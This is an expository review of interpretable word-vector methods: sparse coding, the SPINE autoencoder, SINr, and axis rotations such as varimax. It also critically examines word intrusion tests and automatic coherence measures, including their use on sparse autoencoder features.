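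The codes do well in the last two columns, where a linear classifier uses them, and badly on analogies. The reconstructed vectors show the opposite pattern, although they contain no more information than the codes. A classifier benefits from the 3,000 separate dimensions, as it does with the codes of Faruqui and colleagues. Analogies depend on words with similar meanings having similar codes, which sparse coding does not guarantee. Ideally, the codes for "swim" and "swimming" would differ only in the participle direction, but the code for "swim" contains "walk" and "surf", while the code for "swimming" contains "walking", "surfing" and "volleyball".

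The labels make the film-review classifier directly readable. Its strongest weights are −157 for "dreadful", −153 for "horrible", +150 for "fabulous" and −140 for "dull". The first puzzling term is the 24th, +74 for "shall". The top words for that element are "henceforth", "herein" and "hereafter", so it seems to capture a formal tone that angry reviewers rarely use.

Templeton also ran a word intrusion test with paid online workers. Each question showed the top four words of one dimension and an intruder from its bottom half, and three people answered it. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

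| Vectors | Intruder found |
|---|---|
| Original fastText | 31% |
| Learned dictionary | 77% |
| Word dictionary, label hidden | 80% |
| Word dictionary, label shown | 84% |

Without labels, the word dictionary is not clearly better than the learned one, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Showing the label added four points (p = 0.04), which is fairly weak evidence, especially if the calculation treats three answers to the same question as independent. The share of questions that all three people got right rose only from 67% to 70%.

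### When a label doesn't explain the word

The test covered the cases in which labels work best. It used the codes with a penalty of 0.1, where each word element appears in the codes of 1,167 words on average, but people saw only the top four. It also excluded capitalised words and numbers, where Templeton's analysis found some of the worst labels. The dictionary contains no names or numbers, so the program builds their vectors from whatever ordinary words fit. For example, "noted" helps represent years, and "province", with a negative weight, helps represent the names of celebrities.

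Low weights can be just as hard to explain. "Backers" has a weight of 0.09 on the element "whose", which has the top words "His", "Those", "Her", "Its" and "Their". The element's meaning is clear, but we learn little about "backers" from it. In other cases a weight only corrects for another element. The equation for "Churchill" has 0.84 for "wartime", 0.36 for "statesman" and −0.14 for "astronomer". Templeton suggests that "astronomer" cancels associations of "statesman" that don't apply to Churchill. Zhang and colleagues use non-negative weights, which rule out subtractions like this, but their names for elements are no more help in explaining low weights than Templeton's labels are.

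Some equations make sense only to a reader with the right background knowledge. In the equation for "Coulson", "hacking" has a weight of 0.85, and "solicitors" and "inquiry" have smaller weights. Templeton took Coulson to be a character from the Marvel films and found the equation noisy. It is a much better fit for Andy Coulson, a British newspaper editor who went to prison over phone hacking.

The larger drawback of a fixed dictionary is that some useful directions are not close to any word. Zhang and colleagues list the nearest word to each of 12 learned factors. The nearest to the "female" factor is "dowager", with a similarity of only 0.56. Templeton's dictionary has no general female direction, so "heroine" becomes 0.66 "hero" plus 0.35 "protagonist", with smaller weights on "actress" and "girl". On analogies about family terms, such as "king" and "queen", the original vectors score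 95%, the learned dictionary 66% and the word dictionary 20%. On verb tenses, where Templeton added a direction by hand, the word dictionary scores 60% and the learned one 56%. A fixed dictionary can therefore match a learned one on a distinction that someone thought to include, but a learned dictionary can also capture others.

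## SPINE: a sparse autoencoder for word vectors in 2017

Most of the methods described so far search for the best code separately for each word. In *SPINE* (short for sparse interpretable neural embeddings), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) instead trained a small neural network, an early sparse autoencoder, to compute a word's code in a single step. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, list it in the same table as earlier sparse coding of word vectors and later sparse autoencoders for language models.

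### The network

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. SPINE has one hidden layer, which holds the code. For a word vector x, the encoder computes

z = f(xWₑ + bₑ)

and the decoder turns the code z back into a word vector:

x̃ = zWₒ + bₒ

Here x has 300 numbers and z has 1,000, one for each hidden unit. The matrices Wₑ and Wₒ and the offsets bₑ and bₒ are learned. Each row of Wₒ is a dictionary element, and the decoder sums these rows, weighted by the numbers in z, as in sparse coding.

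The function f, which the paper calls a capped ReLU, sets negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1, and leaves those in between unchanged. Subramanian and colleagues wanted non-negative codes for the same psychological reasons as earlier researchers. They ruled out the sigmoid, a common smooth alternative, because it never reaches exactly zero. An ordinary ReLU reaches zero but has no upper limit, so it's hard to say how active a unit is.

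During training, SPINE adds Gaussian noise to the input, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for GloVe vectors and 0.2 for word2vec. This makes it a denoising autoencoder, which can't rely on tiny details of a vector. With noise, the codes were 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

### Three loss terms

Training minimises the sum of three terms, which had equal weight in the final settings:

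reconstruction loss = average over words of ‖x − x̃‖²

average sparsity loss = sum over units of max(0, ρ − ρ\*)²

partial sparsity loss = average over words of the sum over units of Z(1 − Z)

In the second formula, ρ is a unit's average activation over all the words, and ρ\* is the target. In the third, Z is the activation of one unit for one word.

The reconstruction loss prevents the network from discarding the information in the word vectors. Without it, a code of all zeros would be ideal.

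The average sparsity loss prevents units from being active for too many words. With the chosen target of 0.15, a unit can be fully on for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words without penalty. The idea comes from Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, but Ng's version penalises any deviation from the target, while SPINE penalises only averages above it. SPINE's loss therefore doesn't prevent dead units, which are never active.

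A unit can also meet its target without being sparse. In the paper's example, the target is 0.5 and there are four words. The unit's average activation is 0.5 whether it is fully on for two words and off for the other two, or at 0.5 for all four, so the second term is the same in both cases. The third term is zero when every activation is 0 or 1, but each activation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the sum.

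The slope of Z(1 − Z) is 1 − 2Z. For activations near zero it is close to 1, so the term pushes them down much like an L1 penalty. The push weakens as the activation grows, disappears at 0.5 and then reverses, so strong activations escape the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. The term also makes the cap necessary. Without the cap, an activation of 3 would contribute 3 × (−2) = −6, and the network could lower its loss without limit by raising activations.

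At comparable reconstruction error, codes trained with the partial sparsity loss were 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec than codes trained without it. The paper doesn't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* reports that 85% of the weights in SPINE's codes are zero. If that holds here too, only about 51% of the word2vec weights would be zero without the loss, assuming a relative change, or 18% if the change is in percentage points.

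The published loss still has a loophole because it doesn't limit the size of the decoder's weights. The network could shrink all its activations and enlarge those weights to compensate, as in sparse coding without a limit on the length of the elements. Both sparsity terms would then be nearly zero, even with every unit active for every word. SPINE's training evidently doesn't reach this solution, since most activations are zero, but that depends on how the optimisation proceeds rather than on the objective.

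### The case against a plain L1 penalty

Subramanian and colleagues also tried replacing both sparsity terms with an L1 penalty. To get dimensions as coherent as those from their own loss, they had to set the penalty so high that the reconstruction suffered. When they capped the reconstruction error, their own loss gave more coherent dimensions than the L1 penalty. They measured coherence with an automatic score but don't report the numbers.

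One reason they offer is that the L1 penalty only pushes activations towards 0, while theirs also pushes some towards 1. The other is that the L1 penalty ignores how activity is spread over the units. Suppose there are four words and two units. In one solution, the first unit is off for every word and the second is on for every word. In another, each unit is on for two words. The activations add up to 4 in both solutions, so the L1 penalty is the same, even though the first solution doesn't distinguish between the words. With a target of 0.15, the average sparsity loss is about 0.72 for the first solution and 0.25 for the second.

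The reconstruction loss also discourages the first solution, since a unit that is always on can't help distinguish words. But Subramanian and colleagues report similar patterns in their experiments with the L1 penalty.

### Training and the number of units

SPINE was trained on published 300-dimensional word vectors: GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion tokens, and word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news. Only the 17,000 most frequent words were used, 15,000 for training and 2,000 for choosing hyperparameters.

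Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using the automatic coherence score, which earlier work had found to correlate with human judgements. The most coherent codes reconstructed the vectors badly and did poorly on other tasks, so they limited the reconstruction error and chose the most coherent codes within that limit. Faruqui and colleagues had instead chosen settings by performance on word similarity. This difference probably favours SPINE in comparisons of interpretability. In the comparison using GloVe vectors, people identified the word that did not belong in 68% of SPINE's dimensions and 28% of those from sparse coding.

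A hidden layer of 1,000 units worked best. The dimensions were less coherent with 500 units and more coherent with 2,000 or more, but at the larger sizes performance on other tasks fell severely. In the extreme case where every word had its own unit, the dimensions would be perfectly clear, but the codes for "cat" and "dog" would have nothing in common. It's still surprising that performance fell so early, because the sparse codes of Faruqui and colleagues kept improving up to 3,000 dimensions.

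### Performance on other tasks

The table compares SPINE with the original vectors and with 1,000-dimensional codes from the method of Faruqui and colleagues. Noun phrase bracketing means deciding whether the first two or the last two words of a three-word phrase belong together. The last row shows the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

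| Task | GloVe | Sparse coding of GloVe | SPINE on GloVe | word2vec | Sparse coding of word2vec | SPINE on word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Question types | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Sports news | 95.5 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| Religion news | 79.4 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Computer news | 71.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
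| Noun phrase bracketing | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| Word similarity | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

SPINE beats the original GloVe vectors on six of the seven tasks, but the original word2vec vectors on only three. It does worse than both on word similarity. It beats sparse coding on four tasks with GloVe and on two with word2vec. Some of the differences are tiny. On religion news, for example, word2vec beats SPINE by about four documents out of 717.

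Subramanian and colleagues claim in the abstract that SPINE outperforms popular word embeddings on a range of tasks, which is fair for GloVe but not for word2vec. They attribute the gains to dimensions that directly capture important properties of words, such as being a place name, which a classifier can use. But as with sparse coding, the extra dimensions may explain much of the gain.

Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, found a similar trade-off in vectors trained on medical papers. They scored each dimension by how well its top or bottom words matched one of 93 medical categories. For GloVe, SPINE raised the average score from 8.6 to 18.1, while sparse coding raised it only to 9.9. But sparse coding did slightly better on three classification tasks (71.4% compared with 70.7%), and with skip-gram vectors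 SPINE lost up to 12 points on medical word similarity. The sparse coding method allowed negative weights, so part of SPINE's advantage in interpretability may come from its non-negative codes.

### SPINE and L1 sparse coding, part by part

The decoders are the same except for SPINE's constant offset. The codes differ in how the program finds them, how large the weights can be and what makes them sparse.

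Sparse coding of 15,000 words with 1,000 dictionary elements requires finding 15 million weights as well as the dictionary. SPINE learns about 600,000 numbers and uses them to compute all the weights. It can also encode a new word with one matrix multiplication.

The drawback is that each unit has to apply the same rule to every word. With the earlier dictionary of d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), sparse coding uses d₂ for the vector (0, 4) but not for (3, 4), which d₃ represents on its own. A unit that took the inner product with d₂ would get 4 in both cases. A learned encoder can distinguish the two vectors with weights of (−1/3, 1/3) and an offset of −1/3, which give an activation of 1 for (0, 4) and 0 for (3, 4). But these weights may be wrong for other words, whereas sparse coding solves for the combination of elements separately for each word.

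SPINE's activations are also capped at 1. A unit with an activation of 1 is fully on, and the length of its dictionary element determines how much it contributes. This makes activations easier to compare across dimensions, but a unit can't contribute twice as much to one word as to another that already activates it fully. Words can belong to a dimension to different degrees, which Subramanian and colleagues see as an advantage over binary vectors, but the partial sparsity loss works against this by pushing activations towards 0 or 1.

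Finally, an L1 penalty applies to the sum of the weights in each word's code, whereas SPINE's target applies to each unit's average activation over the vocabulary. A single word can therefore activate hundreds of units. With 85% zeros, the average word activates about 150 of the 1,000 units, far more than the number of properties people list for a word. The paper calls SPINE k-sparse, but SPINE does not limit each word to k active units. The k-sparse autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013 enforces that limit by keeping only the k largest activations, and *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) uses such a layer for sentence vectors.

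Subramanian and colleagues credit SPINE's success to neural networks being more expressive than linear matrix factorisation. This is doubtful, at least for sparse coding, whose dictionary is as linear as SPINE's decoder and whose codes also depend nonlinearly on the word vectors. The different sparsity terms and the choice of settings seem more likely explanations.

### Repeated runs and later variants

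SPINE's dimensions change a lot between runs. *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* reports that words' top five dimensions overlapped by only 7% between two training runs. The paper doesn't explain how it matched dimensions between the runs, which matters because their order is arbitrary.

Its own method keeps SPINE's capped activation and adapts the sparsity losses, but represents each word as a sum of other words' vectors instead of learning a dictionary. The codes are up to 99% zeros, and their dimensions score slightly higher than SPINE's on an automatic measure of coherence. However, each code has one dimension per vocabulary word, so with a vocabulary of 15,000, even a code with 95% zeros would have about 750 active dimensions.

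*SINr* (2021) starts from word co-occurrences and needs neither a neural network nor finished word vectors. It builds a network in which words are linked by how often they occur together. The Louvain method then divides this network into communities, groups of words with many links among themselves, and each community becomes a dimension. A word's weight on a dimension depends on the share of its links that go to that community. If 60% of the links of "tie" went to a clothing community and 30% to a sports community, its weights would be about 0.6 and 0.3. Most words have no links to most communities, so the codes are sparse without a sparsity penalty.

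Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, compared SINr and SPINE on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. People found their dimensions about equally coherent, but SINr took one hour to train, while word2vec and SPINE together took 17 hours and needed a graphics card. SPINE may not need the recommended 4,000 passes through the data, though. Its word similarity scores in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) suggest that 1,000 would be enough.

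They also trained each method ten times on the same English text and compared words' nearest neighbours across runs. With SPINE, usually more than 80% of the neighbours changed from one run to the next, compared with 38% to 50% for word2vec and far fewer for SINr. Some of SPINE's variation comes from its input word2vec vectors, but SPINE evidently adds variation of its own. An explanation of a word based on one run may therefore not hold for the next, even though the similarity scores barely change.

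The methods can also reveal different senses of a word. In the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words, SINr's three strongest dimensions for "mint" concern cooking, guitars and coins. The guitar dimension comes from classified ads for instruments in mint condition. SPINE's first two dimensions are both about food, and the top words in its third are "dial", "screams" and "vibration".

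Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, tested whether a reader could ignore most of a word's active dimensions. They kept only each word's strongest weights and set the rest to zero. Word similarity scores for both SPINE and SINr held up with as few as 50 active dimensions but fell with ten, roughly the number of features they consider manageable for a person.

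## Measuring interpretability with word intrusion tests

The claim that SPINE's dimensions are easier to interpret than those of sparse coding rests on a word intrusion test, as do most comparisons of this kind. People see the top words of one dimension mixed with an intruder, a word that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the intruder. If they usually succeed, the top words presumably have something in common that people can recognise.

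### From topics to word vectors

Word intrusion tests come from research on topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and give every word a probability in each topic. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and asked them to find the intruder. Most people readily pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", which gives them a one in six chance of being right.

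The intruder must have a low probability in the topic, since otherwise it might belong there, and a high probability in some other topic, so that people don't reject it just for being rare. Chang and colleagues also removed proper nouns from the texts because early trials required too much general knowledge. They told participants to judge words by meaning rather than grammar or spelling.

The main result of "Reading Tea Leaves: How Humans Interpret Topic Models" was that topic models that better predicted unseen documents tended to have less coherent topics. A model's fit to the data therefore can't replace human judgement, and the same caution applies to a dictionary's reconstruction error.

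Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell adapted the word intrusion test for word vectors in 2012, and Faruqui et al. and Subramanian et al. used the same method. It ranks the vocabulary by value on one dimension and takes the top four words. The intruder is a random word from the bottom half of that ranking that is also in the top 10% on at least one other dimension. Random guessing would identify the intruder among the five words 20% of the time.

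One item Faruqui and colleagues used was "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". The intruder is "identity", a top word of another dimension. Most readers would probably find it, but perhaps not for the intended reason. "Naval" and "marine" relate to the sea, "industrial" and "technological" to manufacturing, and the two pairs have no obvious connection. "Identity" stands out partly because it is the only word that can't be an adjective. People can therefore answer correctly even when the dimension has no single clear meaning.

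### Scores for dense and sparse vectors

The table shows how often people found the intruder in two studies.

| Study | Original vectors | Dense | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Four sets combined | 57% | 71% | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

Faruqui and colleagues had three judges answer 100 questions about the dense vectors and 100 about the sparse ones. Their table shows that accuracy rose from 57% with the dense vectors to 71% with the sparse ones, though their text calls this a rise in agreement between the judges. Agreement rose from 70% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

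Agreement among workers is a poor substitute for accuracy, as the answers collected by Subramanian and colleagues show. Three paid online workers answered each question. For the original GloVe vectors, all three picked the same word in 22% of the questions, compared with 4% if they had guessed at random, but their majority vote was right only 23% of the time, barely above chance. People seem to find an odd word in almost any list. For example, one GloVe dimension has "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational" among its top words, and many readers would probably pick "kashmir" whatever the intruder was.

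### Why the scores differ so much

The dense vectors scored 57% in one study and only 23% and 26% in the other. The scoring rules can't explain the gap. Faruqui and colleagues averaged the accuracy of individual judges, while Subramanian and colleagues took a majority vote, which should raise the score. If three judges are each right 57% of the time and make independent errors, their vote is right about 68% of the time. Careless online workers don't explain the gap well either, since workers from the same platform did well on SPINE.

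The choice of dimensions is a more likely cause. Faruqui and colleagues took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of their four sets of vectors. The top words on a high-variance dimension can lie far from the rest of the vocabulary, so they may share something distinctive. On a low-variance dimension, the top four words may score only slightly higher than thousands of others. Subramanian and colleagues tested all 300 dimensions of the dense vectors, so their scores better represent a typical dimension. Neither group tested the effect of the selection. It may also matter that two of the four sets Faruqui and colleagues used had only about 50 dimensions.

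The selection of dimensions probably matters even more for the sparse codes, because 25 dimensions are less than 1% of the 3,000 in the GloVe code. Subramanian and colleagues, by contrast, drew 300 dimensions at random from 1,000.

Subramanian and colleagues cut the sparse coding dictionary from 3,000 elements to 1,000 to match SPINE, but otherwise kept the settings that Faruqui and colleagues had recommended for a larger dictionary. With fewer elements to describe the same vocabulary, each element has to serve more words, including unrelated ones. SPINE's coherence also fell when it had fewer units.

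SPINE's settings, by contrast, were tuned on an automatic coherence measure from topic modelling. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, found that such measures closely track human intrusion scores when used to compare whole models. Tuning SPINE this way was therefore close to tuning it for the intrusion test.

Sparse coding scored 71% when Faruqui and colleagues tested it, but 28% and 42% in the comparison with SPINE. The choice of dimensions probably accounts for some of that difference. The smaller dictionary and the settings may account for the rest, and they also put sparse coding at a disadvantage against SPINE. SPINE's lead of 33 to 40 points may therefore reflect how this comparison was set up as much as any advantage of autoencoders. A fair test would give both methods the same number of dimensions and tune both in the same way.

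The advantage of sparse codes over dense vectors is better supported, since it appears in both studies. The weakest evidence for it is the GloVe comparison by Subramanian and colleagues, where sparse coding's lead of five points on 300 questions could easily be due to chance.

### What a high score can hide

The test uses only the strongest words in each dimension. A SPINE unit can be fully active for more than two thousand words, but people see only four of them. Suppose a dimension covers both clothing and football results, and its four strongest words are all clothes. The intruder is then easy to spot and the dimension gets a perfect score, although a label based on those four words would be wrong for "goalless" and "equaliser".

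People can spot the intruder even when the top words don't fit together well. Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, point out that an intruder can be so far from the other words that it hides the differences among them. They showed people five topic words and one intruder, and asked them to pick two intruders instead of one. If the topic words belong together, people have no good reason to prefer any of them as the second choice, so their answers should vary, but if one word fits badly, people should tend to pick it.

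They tried this on 185 topics from Wikipedia. In two of these topics, everyone found the true intruder:

- "canada, canadian, north, ontario, http", with the intruder "shipping"
- "film, series, show, television, films", with the intruder "bubblegrunge"

The standard test can't distinguish the two topics, but second choices were concentrated for the first, presumably on "http", and widely scattered for the second. Across all topics, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.09.

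That number may exaggerate the problem. Morstatter and Liu required the intruder to have a low probability in the topic, but apparently not a high probability in another one. Some of their intruders were very rare words, such as "bubblegrunge" and "anagarika", which people could reject without understanding the topic. Chang and colleagues had required a high probability in another topic to prevent this.

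A coherent dimension can also score poorly on the test. Lau and colleagues compared intrusion scores with people's direct ratings of how well a topic's words fit together, rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. The list "song, actor, clown, play, role, theatre" belongs to a topic with a perfect rating, but its intrusion score was 0.50 because people picked "clown", one of the topic's own words. In "composer, singer, jazz, music, opera, piano", the randomly chosen intruder was "singer", which fits the topic. Conversely, a topic shown as "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist" had a perfect intrusion score but a rating of only 0.14. Chang and colleagues found that people also did somewhat worse when the words on the list were more ambiguous, measured by their number of senses in WordNet.

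Errors like these mostly average out over many topics. Lau and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between intrusion scores and ratings when they compared whole topic models, but only about 0.65 for individual topics. An intrusion score is therefore much better evidence about a whole dictionary than about any one of its elements.

Even if each dimension in a dictionary is coherent, the dimensions that describe a word can be confusing together. Guillot and colleagues note that human evaluations had considered dimensions one at a time, without testing whether a person could make sense of all of a word's active dimensions together. Chang and colleagues had designed a second test for the equivalent question about documents. People see the start of a document and four topics, three that are important in the document according to the model and one that isn't, and have to find the odd topic.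 A version for word vectors could show "tie" with three of its active dimensions and one inactive one.

The word intrusion test measures only whether a dimension's top words have something in common. It doesn't show whether a classifier or language model uses the dimension. To find that out, researchers have to change the dimension's value and see how the output responds.

### Automatic measures

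Human tests are slow and expensive, so Lau and colleagues automated the intrusion test. Their program measures how strongly each word on the list is associated with the others in a large corpus and learns to pick the one that fits worst. It needs no human answers for training because the intruder is already known. For whole topic models, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.91 to 0.95 when the reference corpus came from the same source as the topics. For individual topics, the correlation was about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 between two groups of people.

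A simpler approach skips the intruder and measures how often the top words occur together. The usual measure is normalised PMI:

NPMI(w, w′) = log[p(w, w′) / (p(w) p(w′))] / −log p(w, w′)

Here p(w) is the share of text windows that contain w, and p(w, w′) is the share that contain both words. The numerator is ordinary PMI, which favours rare words. Suppose two words each appear in 1% of windows and together in 0.5%. Their PMI is log 50 ≈ 3.9. If all three percentages were a hundred times smaller, the PMI would be 8.5, even though each word would still appear in half of the other's windows. Dividing by −log p(w, w′) narrows the gap, with scores of 0.74 and 0.86. A topic's coherence is the sum of these scores over all pairs of its top words.

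Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed the use of such measures in 40 papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics than earlier models. None included a systematic human evaluation. Only 28% of the papers for which a reference corpus was relevant stated which one they had used, although the choice affects how well the measures agree with human judgments.

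Hoyle and colleagues then compared two neural models with a classical one, using NPMI, human ratings and intrusion tests. One model was best by NPMI, but none was best by the human evaluations. Among the highest-scoring topics on Wikipedia text, a neural model's "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" had an NPMI of 0.456, and the classical model's "album, band, music, song, released" had 0.285. It is hard to see why most people would find the first easier to understand. NPMI had been validated on classical models, and the neural models reached scores outside the range that anyone had checked. Hoyle and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

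This criticism applies especially to word vectors. Word embeddings are closely related to PMI, so a dimension's top words may score well on co-occurrence for that reason alone. Subramanian and colleagues used a coherence measure as a target, but they then tested the result on people, a step Hoyle and colleagues found missing elsewhere.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) argues that the intrusion test is expensive and gives only a yes-or-no verdict on each dimension. Its method instead compares dimensions with lists of words that people have sorted into categories, and uses no other human judgement. For a category of n words, the method takes the top γn words of a dimension, where γ is a whole number that sets how lenient the score is, and calculates the percentage of the category that appears among them. For example, with 50 animal names and γ = 2, a dimension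 that has 20 of them among its top 100 words scores 40. The method does the same for the dimension's bottom words, keeps the best score over both ends and all categories, and averages over the dimensions.

This score covers many more words than the intrusion test. Samadi and colleagues chose it for their medical vectors because they struggled to find enough people who knew medical terms well enough to spot intruders. But a dimension scores well only if its meaning is on the list of categories. A dimension for superlatives would score badly against a list of noun categories, even if readers found its meaning clear.

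More recent versions of the test replace the human judges with language models. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) used both language models and three human annotators to compare word2vec dimensions with axes found by independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. When the researchers switched from GPT-3.5 to a larger model, the new axes scored significantly higher, while word2vec's score barely changed. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, but a better judge can apparently widen the gap between coherent and incoherent dimensions.

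In the same experiments, the axes usually had a clear meaning at only one end, so a test that counts both ends can reach at most about 50%. The two ends therefore need to be treated separately. Non-negative codes avoid this limit because they have no negative end.

*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) uses a word intrusion score that doesn't require human readers. The score compares the average distance among an axis's top five words with their average distance to an intruder, using ten random intruders for each axis.

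### Intruder tests on sparse autoencoder features

The dictionary elements of modern sparse autoencoders, usually called features, describe contextual activations, so a list of words is not enough to show what they respond to. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, use short passages of text instead. A person or a language model sees five passages of 32 tokens and tries to pick the intruder. Four passages activate the feature, with the activating tokens highlighted. The intruder activates other features but not this one, and a similar number of its tokens are highlighted at random. Random guessing is again correct 20% of the time.

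The test also addresses the problem of looking only at the top examples. Paulo and Belrose sort passages into ten groups by activation strength and take all four activating passages from one randomly chosen group. The resulting score covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

They applied the test to autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. They served as the human judges themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. These results are similar to those for SPINE, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

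Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. The human scores were mostly higher, so the model was apparently not relying on patterns that people can't see. The results depend on the choice of model, and the smallest one tested, Llama 3.1 8B, found only 27% of the intruders.

In a variation, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different strength group. If features were simply on or off and had a single meaning, a judge could only guess which passage was the odd one. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak activation among very strong ones 51% of the time. It found a strong activation among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing, possibly because weak activations vary so much that one of them often looks stranger than the strong one. A label based on a feature's strongest examples may therefore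 fit the weaker ones poorly, and the same may be true of labels for the dimensions of word vectors.

The sample was small, with an average of 10 to 20 questions per feature, and judges who had designed the test may do better than other people. Because the intruder is a random passage, a rough idea of the topic may be enough to find it, as in the police lineup test of discourse atoms. Predicting exactly when a feature will be active is much harder. In earlier work, Paulo and Belrose replaced features' true activations with a language model's predictions while the network was running, to see whether it would still perform well. The results were mostly negative.

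## Rotating the axes or adding more of them

Researchers can get readable dimensions out of word vectors by sparse coding or by rotating the axes of the embedding. Training does not fix these axes, so a researcher can rotate them until each lines up with something meaningful. A rotation preserves every distance and inner product between words, and one matrix multiplication gives a word's new coordinates. But it keeps the number of axes the same, and a 300-dimensional space has only 300 perpendicular axes. An overcomplete dictionary can have thousands of elements, though it changes the distances between words, and a program has to compute which elements each word uses.

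### Three directions in a plane

Take three directions of length one, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose each direction stands for one meaning, and every word has exactly one of the three meanings. Two directions that lie on perpendicular axes must be 0, 90 or 180 degrees apart. The three directions here are 120 degrees apart, so no rotation can put more than one of them on an axis, and words with either of the other meanings have two nonzero coordinates. Axes that aren't perpendicular help only a little. If d₁ and d₂ are the axes, words with the third meaning still have two nonzero coordinates, because the third direction is −d₁ − d₂.

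A dictionary with all three elements gives the meanings the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but the cosine between two meanings changes from −0.5 to 0. The three directions also add up to zero, so (1 + t, t, t) describes d₁ exactly for any number t. Unlike a rotation, this dictionary therefore needs an L1 penalty to select t = 0.

Rotating the axes of a d-dimensional space can give at most d directions their own axis, or 2d if the two ends of an axis count separately. Arora and colleagues found 2,000 discourse atoms in 300-dimensional vectors, far more than either limit. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues settled on only 225 topics in 200 dimensions, so a rotation might have come close to giving each topic its own axis if the topics were nearly perpendicular.

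### Rotations from factor analysis

Psychologists have long rotated axes to make sense of questionnaires. Factor analysis summarises the answers by a few underlying factors, and a rotation then tries to make each question depend mainly on one of them. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, applied this to word vectors, with words in place of questions. They minimised

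(1 − κ) · (word complexity) + κ · (axis complexity)

The word complexity multiplies the squares of a word's coordinates for every pair of axes and adds up the products over all words. The vector (3, 4) contributes 9 × 16 = 144 per pair, while its rotated version (5, 0) contributes nothing, so this term favours words that lie along one axis. The axis complexity does the same for pairs of words on each axis, and favours axes on which few words have large values.

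The number κ sets the balance. Quartimax uses κ = 0 and factor parsimony uses κ = 1. Varimax, the best-known method, uses one divided by the number of words, about 0.000003 here, and parsimax uses a somewhat larger value than varimax. Varimax in effect maximises the variance of the squared coordinates on each axis. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) explains that this makes large values larger and small ones smaller.

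A rotation can find structure only if the data are distributed differently in different directions. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) shows that varimax recovers the underlying factors if they are independent and have heavy tails, meaning that most values are near zero and a few are very large. Such data form streaks, and varimax rotates the axes to align with them.

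Park and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia and compared the rotated vectors with 3,000-dimensional sparse codes made from the same vectors using Faruqui and colleagues' method. Their automatic intrusion score was the average distance from an axis's top five words to an intruder, divided by the average distance among the five. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as close to the five words as they are to each other. The last four columns are for skip-gram vectors.

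| Vectors | Ratio, skip-gram | Ratio, GloVe | Word similarity | Grammatical analogies | Film reviews | Noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.26 | 1.10 | 0.374 | 0.652 | 0.741 | 0.812 |
| Sparse coding | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.390 | 0.594 | 0.751 | 0.836 |
| Non-negative sparse coding | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.384 | 0.480 | 0.761 | 0.829 |
| Varimax | 1.48 | 1.29 | 0.374 | 0.652 | 0.744 | 0.822 |
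| Parsimax | 1.60 | 1.26 | 0.374 | 0.652 | 0.744 | 0.819 |
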